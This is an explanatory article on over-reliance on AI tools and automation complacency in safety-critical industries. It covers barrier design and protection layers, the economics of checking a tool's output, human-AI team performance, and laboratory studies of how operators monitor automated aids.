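# Over-reliance on AI tools in safety-critical engineering and the prevention of major accidents

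## How major accidents are prevented and where AI is used

Over-reliance on AI tools in safety-critical engineering means acting on a tool's output more than its reliability and the consequences of a mistake justify. In chemical plants, refineries, oil and gas fields, nuclear power stations and similar industries, a wrong decision can lead to a major accident, such as a fire, explosion, toxic release or reactor accident that can kill many people or do lasting damage. Companies defend against these accidents with barriers, which are technical, human or organisational measures that stop a hazard from becoming an accident or limit the harm. A person who watches the plant or checks a calculation is often one of those barriers. AI tools have begun to supply some of the information that person reads, and it is an open question how well the person still works as a barrier when the tool is wrong.

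### One hazard from start to finish

An overflowing petrol tank shows how the barriers work together. On 21 October 2009 the Caribbean Petroleum Corporation began unloading more than ten million gallons of petrol (about 38 million litres) from a ship to its terminal at Bayamón, near San Juan in Puerto Rico. The only tank big enough for the whole cargo was in use, so the operators had to split the cargo among four smaller tanks, which would take more than 24 hours. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, or CSB (2015), the federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, one tank reached its limit at 10 pm the following night and the operators fully opened the valve to another, tank 409. The supervisor expected tank 409 to be full at 1 am, but it began to overflow shortly before midnight.

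A tank's control system normally prevents overfilling. A gauge measures the level, and a person or an automatic device stops the flow at the right height. The gauge on tank 409 was a float attached to a measuring tape. An electronic card should have sent the reading to the control room, but it was out of service, so operators wrote the level down by hand once an hour. CSB's *Caribbean Petroleum Tank Terminal Explosion and Multiple Tank Fires* (2015) lists several likely contributors to the overfill, including a faulty gauge and changes in the flow from the ship that nobody could account for in the fill-time estimate as they happened.

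A high-level alarm with its own sensor, and an operator with enough time to respond to it, should back up the control system. Tank 409 had neither this alarm nor the next barrier, an automatic system that shuts off or diverts the flow at a critical level without operator action. The investigators concluded that these additional layers would most likely have prevented the release.

The next safeguard is containment. A wall called a dike (in Britain, a bund) surrounds the tank to hold spilled liquid, but it does little against vapour. The petrol sprayed out of the vents as a fine mist, and the cloud drifted through open dike valves to the low-lying parts of the site. The valves' design made it hard to tell whether they were open, and the lighting was too poor for operators to see the overflow or the cloud. By the time the vapour reached an ignition source near the wastewater plant, it covered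 107 acres (43 hectares).

The last barrier, emergency response, failed too. Neither the company nor the local fire department had the equipment to fight several burning tanks at once, and the fires lasted almost 60 hours. The explosion and fires damaged 17 of the terminal's 48 tanks and about 300 homes and businesses, but nobody died.

### What counts as a protection layer

Safety engineers count only some of these measures as independent protection layers, which are barriers that work regardless of the initiating fault and of whether any other barrier has failed. A British group of regulators, companies and trade unions set out the criteria after a similar explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, requires a protection layer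 to be effective, independent and auditable.

To be effective, a protection layer must detect the danger, determine what to do, and do it in time. A high-level alarm is therefore only one part of a layer, which also includes the operator, the screen or siren that alerts the operator, any radio link, and the valve or pump that stops the flow.

Independent layers of protection cannot share parts. If a tank gauge has failed, an alarm that takes its reading from that gauge earns no credit as a layer. If a valve has stuck open, an operator response that depends on closing that valve earns no credit either. The simplest form of the analysis treats human operators the same way, so if a person's mistake starts the event, that person's response to it is not a separate layer. By the same logic, an AI tool that advises on filling a tank and then interprets the resulting alarm would be a part shared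 by both tasks.

Auditing a protection layer means regularly proving that it still works. Technicians can test a sensor, and where the layer depends on people, HSE recommends emergency exercises and observed practical tests with defined criteria.

Measures that act only after a spill have serious limitations. How well gas detectors work depends heavily on where engineers put them. Firefighting systems cannot stop a vapour cloud from exploding. Sending staff to investigate a suspected leak may put more people inside the cloud, which in still air can explode some time after the flow has stopped. This is why the emphasis is on prevention, and the British benchmark for large petrol tanks is fully automatic overfill protection. An alarm that relies on a human response can still count as protection, but HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits the basic version with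 cutting the risk by a factor of ten at most.

Good barriers make accidents rare, so operators have few to learn from. Suppose a gauge fails dangerously once in ten years, and two independent barriers behind it each catch nine failures in ten. The tank then overflows about once in a thousand years, and most operators will retire without seeing an overflow. Years without an accident are also poor evidence that the barriers work, because a shift on which the alarm isn't needed looks the same whether or not the alarm would have worked. Experience from other sites could fill some of the gap, but CSB found the US national record of incidents at fuel terminals incomplete.

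### AI among the barriers

Machine-learning tools have the same gap in their training data. Plants collect large amounts of data on normal running and very little on faults and accident states, which are often the conditions a company wants its tool to recognise. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024) includes this among its main cautions. The Norwegian assurance company DNV wrote the report for Havtil, the regulator of Norway's oil and gas industry. It is based on published research, existing standards and DNV's own judgement, with no new experiments, so its forecasts are informed opinion.

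Besides emergency shutdown systems, DNV counts systems for control, advice, planning and equipment monitoring as safety-related, because bad information from any of these can lead someone to a dangerous decision. Strict software standards apply only to dedicated safety systems, and few standards exist for advisory and planning tools. DNV therefore expects AI to arrive first where the requirements are lightest, starting with documents and computer code, then advisory tools, and later the control of work such as drilling and lifting. It does not expect AI in dedicated safety functions soon.

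An advisory tool can weaken a barrier even if it doesn't directly control any equipment. Markussen and colleagues give the example of a company that uses continuous data analysis to justify testing equipment less often. If the analysis is wrong, a dangerous fault stays hidden for longer. On a petrol tank, the fault could be a failed level switch that nobody discovers until it is needed.

The report presents the problem as a bowtie diagram, with causes on the left, an unwanted event in the middle and consequences on the right. The unwanted event is an AI-based system delivering data or a command that makes the operation unsafe. Several barriers can still stop the event from escalating: a manual override, a separate control function, a shutdown system, or a rule that keeps people out of the danger zone. An override that runs on the same hardware as the AI does not count as independent. All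 of these barriers except keeping people away depend on a person or a system first detecting the problem.

DNV expects this detection step to be the main difficulty in many cases. A tool may raise no alarm in a situation missing from its training data. If a single measurement, such as pressure, defines the safe limit, an ordinary sensor can trip the plant whatever the AI does. Otherwise, an operator has to infer from raw readings that something is wrong. Markussen and colleagues argue that deep knowledge of the process is usually far more useful for this than knowledge of the algorithm. They doubt that operators who have grown used to accepting a system's proposals can do it reliably, and warn that such operators may not be able to act as an independent barrier. They recommend that the industry look for ways to automate the detection.

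### Who relies on AI tools

Some of the most closely described trials of AI tools have involved **control-room operators**. At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, pressure disturbances kept tripping a compressor and shutting down a coker, a unit that cracks heavy oil into lighter products. Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) describes a pilot in which a machine-learning tool from Honeywell, an automation supplier, warned operators of five drops in steam pressure, on average 12 minutes ahead. The tool only gave advice, and operators used the time to switch off less important equipment. The compressor kept running. Five events is a small sample, and the article doesn't report how many drops the tool missed or how many false warnings it gave. Both counts are needed to judge how far to rely on it. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases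 AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports that Honeywell put a related assistant on sale in April 2026, after pilots at TotalEnergies and Chevron in which its predictions came 5 to 10 minutes before the alarms.

The Port Arthur project also included alarm guidance. New operators there often struggled to recognise situations they had never seen, so the software searches old alarm logs and plant diagrams to show what happened last time and which response worked. This should help most with recurring problems and least with events that have no precedent at the plant.

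Guidance of this kind is also a response to alarm floods, when alarms come faster than anyone can read them and an operator can miss the one that matters. Plants can also reduce alarms without AI. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery* reports that a Romanian refinery generated more than two million alarms a month, or about 46 a minute across the site. Its engineers cut the number to under 50,000 a month, mostly by using dashboards and trend charts to find and correct badly set alarms. An industry guideline, EEMUA 191, recommends no more than one alarm per operator every ten minutes in steady running.

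Some control-room tools now make automated decisions as well as recommendations. Honeywell (2026) introduced one such system, Experion Cognition, in June 2026 after a proof of concept at the petrochemical company Borouge's complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. According to *Honeywell Powers Industry First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), the trial ran in a live production environment, and Borouge saw the potential for efficiency gains of up to 20%. These claims come from the seller and its customer, and the gains are only potential. Honeywell also presents the system as a response to the retirement of experienced staff, because it would let less experienced operators run a plant as a veteran would. Those operators are the least likely to have the deep process knowledge that DNV considers necessary for catching a tool's mistakes.

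**Field and maintenance staff** mostly receive predictions and alerts from AI and decide for themselves what to do. In the same pilot at Port Arthur, AI forecast when crews would need to steam-blast coke out of the feed coils, so that supervisors could have people ready. The forecast was right, but the team tested it only once. An undated trade article in BIC Magazine lists ExxonMobil, Chevron, BASF and other companies that use AI to predict equipment failures. ExxonMobil also uses software to check refinery camera footage and alert staff to hazards, and Marathon Petroleum scans its pipeline routes for leaks from a patrol plane. The article gives no error rates for any of these tools.

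Engineers use AI mainly to find and write documents. In August 2026, after a six-month pilot, the software company Atomic Canyon (2026) opened its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant to nuclear plants across North America. Staff ask questions in plain language and receive answers that cite the source records. They can also search the industry's reports of past events by meaning as well as by keyword. A feature still in development would guide users through troubleshooting, bringing the assistant closer to diagnosis. Engineers also try AI on hazard studies and licensing papers. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that in a US Energy Department test in March 2026, AI turned a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day instead of the usual four to six weeks. These tools advise or draft, and a person remains responsible for the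 result.

Regulators have moved more cautiously. In August 2025, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission launched SimplifAI, an internal chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model and answers employees' questions from the agency's own documents. Most of the agency's other AI uses were still pilots in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that the agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, later said she wanted technical reviewers to find relevant information faster without any loss in the quality or independence of decisions.

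### What people hope to gain, and what may go wrong

Much of this use of AI could make plants safer. Twelve minutes' warning of a pressure drop is useful, as is finding a forgotten incident report before someone repeats the mistake. ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes an exercise in which regulators, plant operators and technologists examined a tool for spotting anomalies in live nuclear plant data. They saw scope for earlier detection and wider safety margins, but also insisted on keeping defence in depth, the nuclear industry's term for layered barriers.

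Research on older automation gives reason to expect three problems with the human layer. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it has usually worked. Automation bias is using a tool's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Deskilling is losing a skill because a tool now does the work.

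## When reliance becomes over-reliance

Trusting a tool is different from relying on it. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people come to depend on machines, Lee and See define trust as an attitude: the expectation that a machine or person will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. Trust makes it more likely, but so do a heavy workload and doubts about one's own skill. An operator may distrust a tool and still follow its advice because the shift is busy and they have no other information, while another may think well of the same tool but never open it because doing the job by hand is quicker. Operators who say in a survey that they are sceptical of a tool have therefore given only weak evidence that they check it.

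An operator can follow a tool's wrong advice without over-relying on it. Suppose a diagnostic tool is right 95 times in 100, the operator alone is right 80 times in 100, and nothing on the screen shows which cases the tool gets wrong. Following the tool is then the better choice, even in the five cases where it is wrong. Conversely, an engineer who signs off a tool's relief-valve calculation without reading it may have over-relied on the tool even if every number is correct.

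Many experiments ignore this distinction and count it as over-reliance whenever a person accepts a wrong recommendation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this way of counting leads to contradictions. People with an AI tool often do better than people alone but worse than the tool alone, so it seems they should have followed it more. Yet by the usual count, most of their losses come from accepting wrong advice, so it seems they should have followed it less.

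Guo and colleagues look only at cases where the person and the tool disagree. They define over-reliance as siding with the tool more often than a perfectly rational decision-maker would with the same information. They distinguish reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too often or too seldom overall, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. An operator who overrides one recommendation in ten may have the right rate but override the wrong ones, and telling that operator to trust the tool less would not help.

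### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley on how people use automation. "Use" means voluntarily switching automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor or decide badly. "Disuse" is neglecting automation that could have helped. "Abuse" is when designers or managers automate a job without regard to the effect on the people doing it, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation.

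False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they are hard to avoid when the hazard is rare. Suppose a leak occurs in one hour out of 10,000, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of leaks but also sounds in 1 per cent of the hours without one. It will produce about a hundred false alarms for every real one. An operator who ignores every alarm will nearly always be right, but will also ignore the one for a real leak.

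Simply making people warier of a tool would therefore replace misuse with disuse. Lee and See instead propose calibrated trust, which matches what the tool can do. Trust should have good resolution, so that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust. It should also be specific to the function and the moment. At the Port Arthur refinery, for instance, an operator might reasonably trust the software's warnings of falling steam pressure but be much more careful with its alarm guidance during an event new to the plant.

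People can base trust on a tool's past performance, on how it works, or on what its designers built it to do. Rare events provide little past performance to judge by, so the other two matter more. An operator who knows that a tool was trained only on data from steady operation has a reason to doubt it during start-up, even if it has never failed.

People do not always adjust their reliance on a tool to its performance, even when they have evidence of how well it works. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review of research on complacency (Gawron, 2019), describes computer experiments by Riley in which students could hand over a simple sorting task to an automatic aid. Only 35 per cent used it under normal conditions and 50 per cent under a high workload, and the share did not fall after the aid failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the aid throughout its failure. These were simple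 laboratory tasks with no danger to anyone, so the percentages are a poor guide to behaviour in a refinery, but the results suggest that people are slow to correct both under-use and over-use.

### When a check is worth its cost

Whether it is reasonable to accept an output unchecked depends on four quantities. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the tool is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of checking.

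If a tool is wrong once in a thousand uses (p), a check finds half of its errors (d), and an error that gets through costs 10 million dollars (L), then the check saves an average of p × d × L = 0.001 × 0.5 × 10,000,000 = 5,000 dollars per use. The check costs 100 dollars of an engineer's time, so it saves fifty times its cost. It would cost more than it saves only if the tool were wrong less than once in 50,000 uses.

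The loss L depends on the barriers behind the check. If an accident would cost $1 billion and two independent barriers each stop nine errors in ten, the expected loss is $10 million. If both barriers take their data from the same faulty tool, they may fail together, and L rises towards $1 billion. The formula also puts a money value on deaths. It can give good reason to carry out a check, but only weak reason to drop one where lives are at stake.

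Personal experience leads most users to the opposite conclusion. About 61 per cent of them will see no error in their first 500 uses, since 0.999 to the power 500 is about 0.61. Checking every output does little to correct this impression, because the check misses half the errors. About 78 per cent of people who check all 500 outputs will find nothing after spending 50,000 dollars. The checks will look like a waste to them, although checking saves an average of 2.5 million dollars per person across everyone who does it.

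A clean record of 500 uses is also weak statistical evidence. At 95 per cent confidence, it shows only that the tool's error rate is below about 0.6 per cent, six times the true rate in this example. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a mathematical treatment of the time that AI saves, gives a rule of thumb for showing that an error rate is below a threshold: the number of outputs audited without finding an error must be at least three divided by the threshold. For a threshold of one in 50,000, that means 150,000 clean audits, more than any engineer will ever see, and each must be thorough enough to catch any error.

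People seem to make a rough calculation like this. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that they weigh the effort of verifying an output against what they expect to gain. If so, some over-reliance is a sensible response to bad information about p. It may also be a response to bad incentives, since the person who checks spends c in time and effort, while L falls mostly on others.

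The same reasoning suggests that buyers should ask about more than a tool's accuracy. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, recommends asking vendors whether the tool can detect when it is wrong and whether a reader can trace its citations. Both features make checking easier or more effective. The nuclear assistant from Atomic Canyon, for example, cites its source records, which makes checking easier for anyone who opens them. The paper concludes that a tool is not worthwhile where checking takes nearly as much effort as making the decision from scratch, as in work that depends heavily on judgement.

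### When the tool is better than the person

The simple rule leaves out one cost: a checker may overturn a correct answer. If f is the chance of this happening and K is what it costs, the check is worth making only if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × K

Suppose the engineer in the example wrongly rejects one correct output in a hundred. If each wrong rejection causes a short delay costing 10,000 dollars, this adds about 100 dollars to the average cost of a check, and the check is still well worth doing. If a wrong rejection costs as much as a missed error, it adds about 100,000 dollars, and the check does far more harm than good. A person who is less accurate than the tool can therefore still be a useful check when rejecting an output is safe, such as when it pauses a tank transfer, but may make matters worse when accepting and rejecting are both dangerous.

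*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

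People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the sample used the same set-up for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits Guo and colleagues' discrimination loss, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

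The type of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations showed a performance loss in decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27), which made up about 85 per cent of the results. They showed a slight gain in creating open-ended content (g = 0.19), but it was not statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

The pattern has held up with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, combinations again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduced this deficit to −0.20. In exploratory findings, combinations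 did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, and explanations now went with larger gains over people alone. The agents could have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular plant because results varied widely between experiments, and the participants in the 2024 analysis included doctors, students and online workers. More importantly, average accuracy is the wrong measure for a safeguard. A person using a tool could score slightly below the tool alone and still catch the one error that would have caused a release. The meta-analyses do not report the rate at which people caught the tool's errors, which is d in the checking rule.

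A person who has different information from the tool can also catch its errors without having better judgement. An operator who could never match the tool's forecast of tank levels can still notice that the ship has pumped out more petrol than the tank gauges show.

### When the tool is weakest in rare conditions

A tool can be accurate on average and still fail when it matters most. Suppose a tool is wrong only once in 100,000 uses during normal running but half the time in an abnormal plant state, which comes up once in a thousand uses. Its overall accuracy is about 99.95 per cent. With the same costs as before, a check in normal running saves 50 dollars on average and costs 100, so it isn't worth making. In the abnormal state, a check saves 2.5 million dollars on average. Even if a busy operator catches only one error in ten, a check there still saves 500,000 dollars.

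The ideal user would skip checks in routine conditions and always check in the abnormal state. This is hard to learn from experience because after 500 uses, 61 per cent of users will never have used the tool in the abnormal state. They may conclude that checking isn't worthwhile, which will have been true in every case they have seen.

The p in the rule therefore has to be the chance of an error under present conditions, which is why Lee and See want trust to change with the situation. But someone has to recognise the change. A company can easily list some warning signs in advance, such as a start-up or an instrument out of service, and require a check whenever one is present, however good the tool's record, but the list will not include combinations of faults that nobody foresaw.

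### Measuring over-reliance on language models

The standard measures of reliance come from experiments in which a person receives one piece of advice and makes one decision. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues review these measures in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025). The simplest is agreement, the share of final answers that match the tool's, but it also counts people who would have given the same answer anyway. Switch fraction avoids this by recording how often people drop their first answer for the tool's. For numerical estimates, weight of advice measures how far people move from their first figure towards the tool's. If an engineer estimates a flow at 40 tonnes an hour, reads the tool's figure of 60 and settles on 55, the engineer has moved three-quarters of the way and the weight is 0.75.

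These measures fit language models badly because a chatbot's influence builds up over many exchanges, and a long answer can be right in some parts and wrong in others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a draft survives into the final text, whether people open the cited sources, and how often they accept errors that researchers have planted. For safety work, planted errors are the most useful of these because they give a direct estimate of d, whereas a draft may survive unchanged because it was good.

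*Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners. Many said they routinely used language models in their daily work, and some consulted them before documentation or colleagues, though they said they still verified the output. The researchers see signs of over-reliance in this. But consulting the tool first is over-reliance only if the later checks are too weak for the stakes, and a survey cannot show how many errors those checks catch.

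### What more accurate tools change

Better tools make fewer errors, but they can also lead people to check less. In Lijo's model, a worker chooses how long to check a draft so as to minimise the total time spent, including time lost to missed errors. In one example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to fix, while a missed error wastes 600 minutes. Checking is worthwhile as long as the tool makes errors in more than about 0.85 per cent of drafts. Above that rate, the worker responds to a better tool by checking less, and the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85 per cent. Improvements therefore make the work faster but no safer until the tool's error rate falls below that threshold.

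The model also predicts that over-trust loses more time than under-trust. If the tool errs often enough, a worker who believes it to be ten times more accurate than it is saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall. A worker who believes it to be ten times less accurate than it is loses only 7 minutes. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly people find errors, and Lijo tested the predictions only on an AI reviewer. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs when told that the source of the drafts was ten times more accurate than it was, and in none when told its true accuracy.

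More capable tools may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Ibrahim and colleagues expect this because the outputs become more convincing. Suppose the tool in the 10-million-dollar example improves tenfold, to one error in 10,000 uses, while the chance that a check finds an error falls from one in two to one in ten. The plant is safer even without a check, because the expected loss is 1,000 dollars per use, compared with 5,000 dollars for the old tool with a check. But a check now saves only 100 dollars per use, exactly what it costs, and 95 per cent of users will see no error in 500 uses.

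By then the person adds very little protection. A check that finds one error in ten cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. It would have to find nine in ten to reduce the risk by a factor of ten, which is the most HSE allows for a basic operator response.

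## Complacency in monitoring automation

To find an error in a tool's output, control room operators often have to check the raw data, such as the level gauge behind a forecast of when a tank will be full. A person is complacent if they sample a system's raw data less often than a stated standard requires. Gawron notes that NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System defines complacency as a kind of self-satisfaction that makes people less watchful, but a definition based on behaviour is more useful because nobody can see self-satisfaction.

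Suppose a company requires operators to compare a tool's forecast with the level gauge every 15 minutes while a tank is filling. An operator who does so once an hour is complacent, even if the tank never overflows. If the gauge shows signs of trouble for 20 minutes before an overflow, an operator who checks every 15 minutes will always see them, but one who checks hourly will see them only a third of the time.

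### The 1993 experiment

The best-known experiment on complacency used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well 40 people noticed the failures of an automated monitoring system. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes in more detail an experiment with 24 adults aged 19 to 43, which appears to be the main part of this work.

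Participants manually used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level, while the automation monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one of the pointers drifted away from its normal position. If the automation detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

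For some participants, the automation's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of this group and 9 for the other half. For the remaining participants, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Each person completed four 30-minute sessions, and the automation stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were much worse at noticing its failures than people with variable automation. From the fifth block onwards, the variable group caught more than 80 per cent of the faults the automation missed. The constant group's rate stayed low until the automation shut down, then rose, but never reached the other group's level. Both groups had done equally well when they monitored the gauges by hand in training.

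Surprisingly, when the automation's reliability was constant, people whose system missed seven faults in every block monitored it about as badly as people whose system missed two. The difference was not significant. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected consistency to matter, because people tend to form a fixed view of a device that always behaves the same way. But if their trust had been calibrated, people should also have watched the less reliable system more closely.

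The effect disappeared when monitoring the gauges was the only task. People then noticed failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable.

These results came from a laboratory where failures occurred every few minutes, but a plant operator might go months without seeing one. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still be a problem with automation that is 99 to 100 per cent reliable, but they did not test this.

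### Counting the checks

The 1993 experiment measured which faults people missed, but not how often they looked at the gauges. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey counted these checks in a process-control simulation. Users supervised a spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Tank levels, flow rates and trend graphs stayed hidden until the user clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers worked out which readings a user would need to verify each diagnosis, and measured the share of those readings the user opened before accepting the diagnosis.

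Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21 per cent of users in an experiment followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Those users had generally done too little to verify the aid's diagnoses. People who had experienced failures of the aid in training checked it more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it might fail.

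*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) describes a companion experiment with 23 engineering students. All learned to diagnose faults by hand and were warned that the aid could fail. For about half, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. In the test, this first group opened an average of 19 readings a minute while the aid showed no fault, compared with 14 in the warning-only group. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18 per cent of the first group overlooked it, compared with 80 per cent of the warning-only group. At the second missed fault, the rates were 18 and 22 per cent, so a single failure seems to have made the warning-only group more watchful.

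The students did not extend this caution to the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened only about 60 per cent of the readings relevant to verifying them. In the same laboratory's earlier work, people who were given wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not look at the readings more often between alarms. People seem to become wary of the function that failed, not of the whole tool. An operator who has seen an assistant miss an alarm may therefore keep accepting its explanations of other alarms.

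The effect of a failure can last for hours. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 engineering students on a later version of the simulation. In the two groups that worked for two hours, participants who received a wrong diagnosis at the start later opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 per cent for those who had not. Neither group's checking declined significantly during the session, although the aid had been right up to 20 times in a row. However, the participants were students in a laboratory who knew that the aid could fail.

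### Competing tasks and expert users

Complacency is usually explained by limited attention. When an operator has several tasks, the manual ones visibly suffer if neglected, while the automated one usually goes well without attention, so the operator checks it less and less. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, concludes that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and uses the same account of attention to link complacency with automation bias.

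This account fits the difference between the two conditions in the 1993 experiment. Some evidence from real flights also supports it. Gawron describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents reported between 1986 and 1992 in which aviation staff had lost track of the situation. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. Because the reports were voluntary, they do not show how often such failures happen.

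A trade-off between tasks cannot fully explain poor monitoring of automation. Gawron also describes an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, in which 40 students completed a questionnaire on their attitudes to automation and then worked on tasks like those used in 1993. Students with a high score for "complacency potential" were worse at monitoring the automation. They were also worse at manual tracking, which they should have done better if they had simply shifted their attention to it. These students tended to score higher on questionnaires about boredom and everyday lapses of attention, so the complacency scale may partly measure how attentive people are in general.

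The 2010 review found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The evidence on AI advice is more encouraging for people doing their own jobs. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), all four studies that found no automation bias had tested specialists on tasks suited to their work. Three other studies with specialists and realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it than the rest. Many of the studies that did find it had used paid online workers with little reason to check anything. But a specialist judging one recommendation at a time has fewer distractions than someone supervising a whole process.

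In a plant, a control-room operator who is filling a tank while dealing with alarms from two other units is in much the same position as the participants with three tasks. An engineer who has set aside an hour to review one calculation is closer to those who only had to watch the gauges. If the attentional account is right, the operator is more at risk of complacency, although the engineer may still check badly for other reasons.

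### When a missed fault is not complacency

In 2000, the human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a fault does not prove an operator was complacent. A person can only look at one thing at a time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some signals. To prove complacency, researchers have to show that the operator checked the data less often than an optimal monitor would.

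In the tank example, if the gauge shows signs of trouble for only ten minutes before the overflow, an operator who follows the company's rule exactly and checks every 15 minutes will miss them one time in three. Calling this complacency would blame the operator for a bad rule. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation safety consultancy, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

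The objection applies directly to the 1993 experiment. A fault that went unnoticed lasted ten seconds, so a person who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would have caught about a third of the faults at best. Parasuraman and colleagues had told participants to focus on the two manual tasks as well as supervise the automation. The number of missed faults does not show how participants should have divided their time between these duties, so it cannot show whether a glance every 30 seconds was too seldom.

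*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to answer this question by assigning penalties to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation of this kind. In the model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. When the researchers applied the model to existing data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The researchers therefore doubted that complacency explained the poor monitoring, although their result does not explain why these people monitored inefficiently in the first place.

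In the 1993 data, the group with variable automation caught many more faults than the group with constant automation, yet did no worse at tracking or fuel management. The constant group could apparently have watched the gauges more closely without any measurable loss elsewhere. This is one good reply to the objection, because it makes it unlikely that they were dividing their attention in the best possible way. The evidence is still indirect, since nobody recorded where they looked.

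The process-control experiments come closer to what Moray and Inagaki asked for, but only for checks on diagnoses, where they compare each user's checks with a list of the readings needed. Bahner and colleagues counted clicks during the quiet periods between alarms but had no standard for how many were enough. They also found that students who overlooked the first missed alarm had not sampled significantly less than those who noticed it. The sample was so small that the comparison could easily have missed a real difference, but it illustrates why a missed fault is poor evidence of complacency.

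Whether users appear complacent can also depend on which checks they are expected to make. In the 2012 experiment, Manzey and colleagues distinguished between all the readings that could help to verify a diagnosis and the smaller number that were strictly necessary. Over three 40-minute blocks, 42 users of the aid opened fewer and fewer of the helpful readings but continued to open about 93.5 per cent of the necessary ones, so they had mostly stopped making checks they could do without. They skipped more of the necessary steps on the hardest diagnoses, completing 91.1 per cent of them, compared with 97.6 per cent on the easiest.

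Checking all the necessary readings is not always optimal. Under the checking rule, the right amount of checking also depends on the chance of an error, the loss it would cause and the effort checking takes. The researchers had told users to verify every diagnosis, so users who skipped a reading did not follow the instructions, but they did not necessarily make a bad decision.

### Is complacency just a label?

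In 2004, the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called complacency a folk model, an everyday label that sounds like an explanation but only restates what happened. For example, an investigator says that an operator missed a fault because of complacency, but the only evidence of complacency is the missed fault, so no observation could prove the explanation wrong.

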